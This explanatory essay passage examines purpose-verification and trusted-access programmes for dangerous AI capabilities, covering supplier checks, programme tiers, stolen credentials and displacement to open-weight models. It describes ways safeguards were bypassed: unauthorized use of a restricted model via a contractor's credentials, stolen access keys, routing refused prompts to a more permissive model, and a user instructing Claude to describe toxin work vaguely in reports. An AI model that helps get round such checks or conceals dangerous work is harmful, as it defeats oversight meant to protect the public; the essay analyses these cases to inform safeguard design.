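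Chemical suppliers can report buyers who give implausible answers. The EU's rules on explosives precursors require sellers to report suspicious transactions, and a 2011 case in Texas, outside the reach of those rules, shows how a report can work. According to the US Justice Department, a student tried to order concentrated phenol, which can be made into an explosive, and the supplier reported the order to the FBI as suspicious. The student falsely claimed a link to a university and said the phenol was for personal research off campus, then grew frustrated with the questions, cancelled the order and tried another company. The FBI was already investigating, and a court later sentenced the student to life in prison.

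The student's lie was no better or worse than one a stalker might tell a chatbot. It failed because the supplier had a name, a delivery address and somebody to call. But this case ended in an arrest, and it doesn't show how many such orders suppliers have filled. The student had already bought two concentrated acids without being stopped.

Companies that make DNA to order also check their customers. Under US government guidance, they should confirm that a customer is legitimate and, when an order matches a dangerous sequence, find out what it is for. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered fragments that together would be enough to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. The researchers had disguised the orders with simple tricks, so many companies' software may never have flagged them, and companies don't ask about purpose unless an order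 is flagged. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the sequence checks than against asking about purpose.

### How trusted-access programmes work

AI companies now have their own version of these checks. Because security testers and criminals need the same text, the companies block it for the general public and unlock it for people who apply. OpenAI opened its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for applicants willing to provide more proof, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The programme is now called Daybreak.

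Applicants to Daybreak may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they want help with. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approved users get fewer refusals, but only when they switch Daybreak on for a request. OpenAI limits the work to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and doesn't let members extend their access to customers.

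Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October, when they replaced a single level of access.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants provide | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity or company checks; description of defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis |
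| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Organization-level review | Fewer refusals on stronger models, plus specialized cybersecurity models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business checks; description of security work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of testing work, such as accreditation or certified staff | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |
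| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids |

Anthropic demands more evidence for tiers that unlock more dangerous capabilities, roughly as the theory of costly verification recommends. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. For the higher tiers, it prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A team that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one, which gives a small team less reason to exaggerate, as the shortlist does.

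Applicants still vouch for much of the information they provide. Organizations attest that they use strong login security and, for the upper tiers, that they run background checks. An in-house red team (employees who attack their own company's systems to test them) confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check that a testing firm exists and that its staff hold certificates, but it can't easily check that the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. So the programmes mostly verify who the applicants are and what they do for a living. They still rely on applicants to state their purpose truthfully, though applicants now have something to lose by lying.

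OpenAI's contract imposes some of that loss, which raises L in the inequality. Under the terms published when the programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber, giving false information on the application or failing to report a change is a material breach. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Customers other than some government bodies must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties if someone uses their access in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

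OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* similarly requires a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission, and limits use to the activities in the approved application. The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists, in the United States in April 2026, organizations had to show legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper controls against abuse, and access restricted to approved users. Since September, eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic was less far along in August 2026, when its Fable model still blocked professional biology queries and the company was working with the US government on access for life scientists to its more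 restricted Mythos models.

Anthropic argues in its misuse report that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities, because a request filter can't reliably recognize intent in highly technical work. In one case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, mostly with a therapeutic aim, and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. The filter let most of the work through, as designed, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

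Checking a user's institution can fail because the institution itself may be the danger. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Those researchers could have sincerely stated a harmless purpose, so a penalty for lying would not have deterred them, and their stated purpose would have matched their institute's official mission.

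### Stolen and borrowed access

OpenAI and Anthropic don't say on their programme pages how many applicants they reject or how often approved members misuse their access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says only that the measures should meaningfully reduce the risk and that OpenAI doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. The closest evidence of results is in Anthropic's misuse report. None of the cases it published from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is consistent with restricted access working, but those models also have stronger filters, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

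The best-known breach did not involve a false application. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it would release the model to a limited number of companies. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used that person's credentials and located the model using details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but Fortune (2026) reported about two weeks later that the group still had access.

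Criminals steal credentials too. Anthropic describes hackers who took a company's AI access key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Even if a company states its purpose honestly, a thief with its key gets the same trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by making credentials harder to steal or reuse. OpenAI requires individual members to hold a key that can't be copied to another device. Anthropic makes Defense Access members replace their access keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the hackers to about a week, and it will stop accepting such keys on December 15, 2026.

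Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks for Daybreak Blue, removed the affected people's access and asked them to reapply.

### Who pays for the proof

Honest testers who join these programmes give up some privacy. Anthropic may ask for a passport or other photo ID and a live selfie. It also requires members, apart from a few exempt organizations, to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. That data may include details of unfixed flaws in a client's network, which the client might reasonably not want a third company to hold. But monitoring makes a false statement risky, so a provider that dropped it would lose most of the deterrent.

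Other honest users can't get access at all. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that unlock exploit writing. A small testing firm without formal accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent proof of work, so a new firm can't qualify. Daybreak isn't available in every region. A talented teenager who looks for security bugs is too young for it, even with a certificate.

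The tracker request is harder than any of these. A fleet manager can show a business registration, but no registry lists people who fear that an ex-partner is following them. Some could show a police report or a court order, but many haven't gone to the police, and a frightened person might sensibly refuse to upload a passport to learn where to look under a car. A stalker may well have valid papers, including a registration document for a car the couple once shared. For this request, the guide that requires no proof serves drivers better than a full answer that requires it.

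### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who won't risk lying to one assistant can ask another. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the requests, keeps a record or closes an account. The user can also remove any question about purpose.

Anthropic saw attackers use alternatives to Claude. The platform for virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for prompts Claude would refuse, and its developer wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. A researcher in China who was building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network. A group in Yemen working on guided weapons had built an offline simulation toolkit, so losing its Claude accounts didn't end its work.

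Having to switch models can still hinder an attacker. Another researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and Anthropic's filters blocked that work on all but its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher kept planning with those models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best one that people can use without stating a purpose or giving proof.

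In the tracker example, the 100 units of harm per stalker should include only harm the stalker couldn't do without the assistant. Suppose a new open model with no safeguards would let a stalker do 40 of those units anyway. The assistant then adds 60, and answering everyone scores 980 − 1,200 = −220, still worse than refusing. If the open model accounts for 60 of the 100, the assistant adds only 40, and answering everyone scores 980 − 800 = 180, so the provider would do better to answer everyone without asking their purpose. Honest users can also turn to the open model, which lowers the value of the assistant's answer to them, so the real threshold depends on which group is more ready to switch.

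Displacement also makes a programme look better than it is. In the inequality, V is how much more the provider's answer is worth to the attacker than one from the next-best source. As open models improve, V falls and fewer attackers lie to the provider, so the number of false declarations drops even if the number of attacks doesn't. Testers the provider turned away may also switch to open models, and then nobody has a record of what either group asked.
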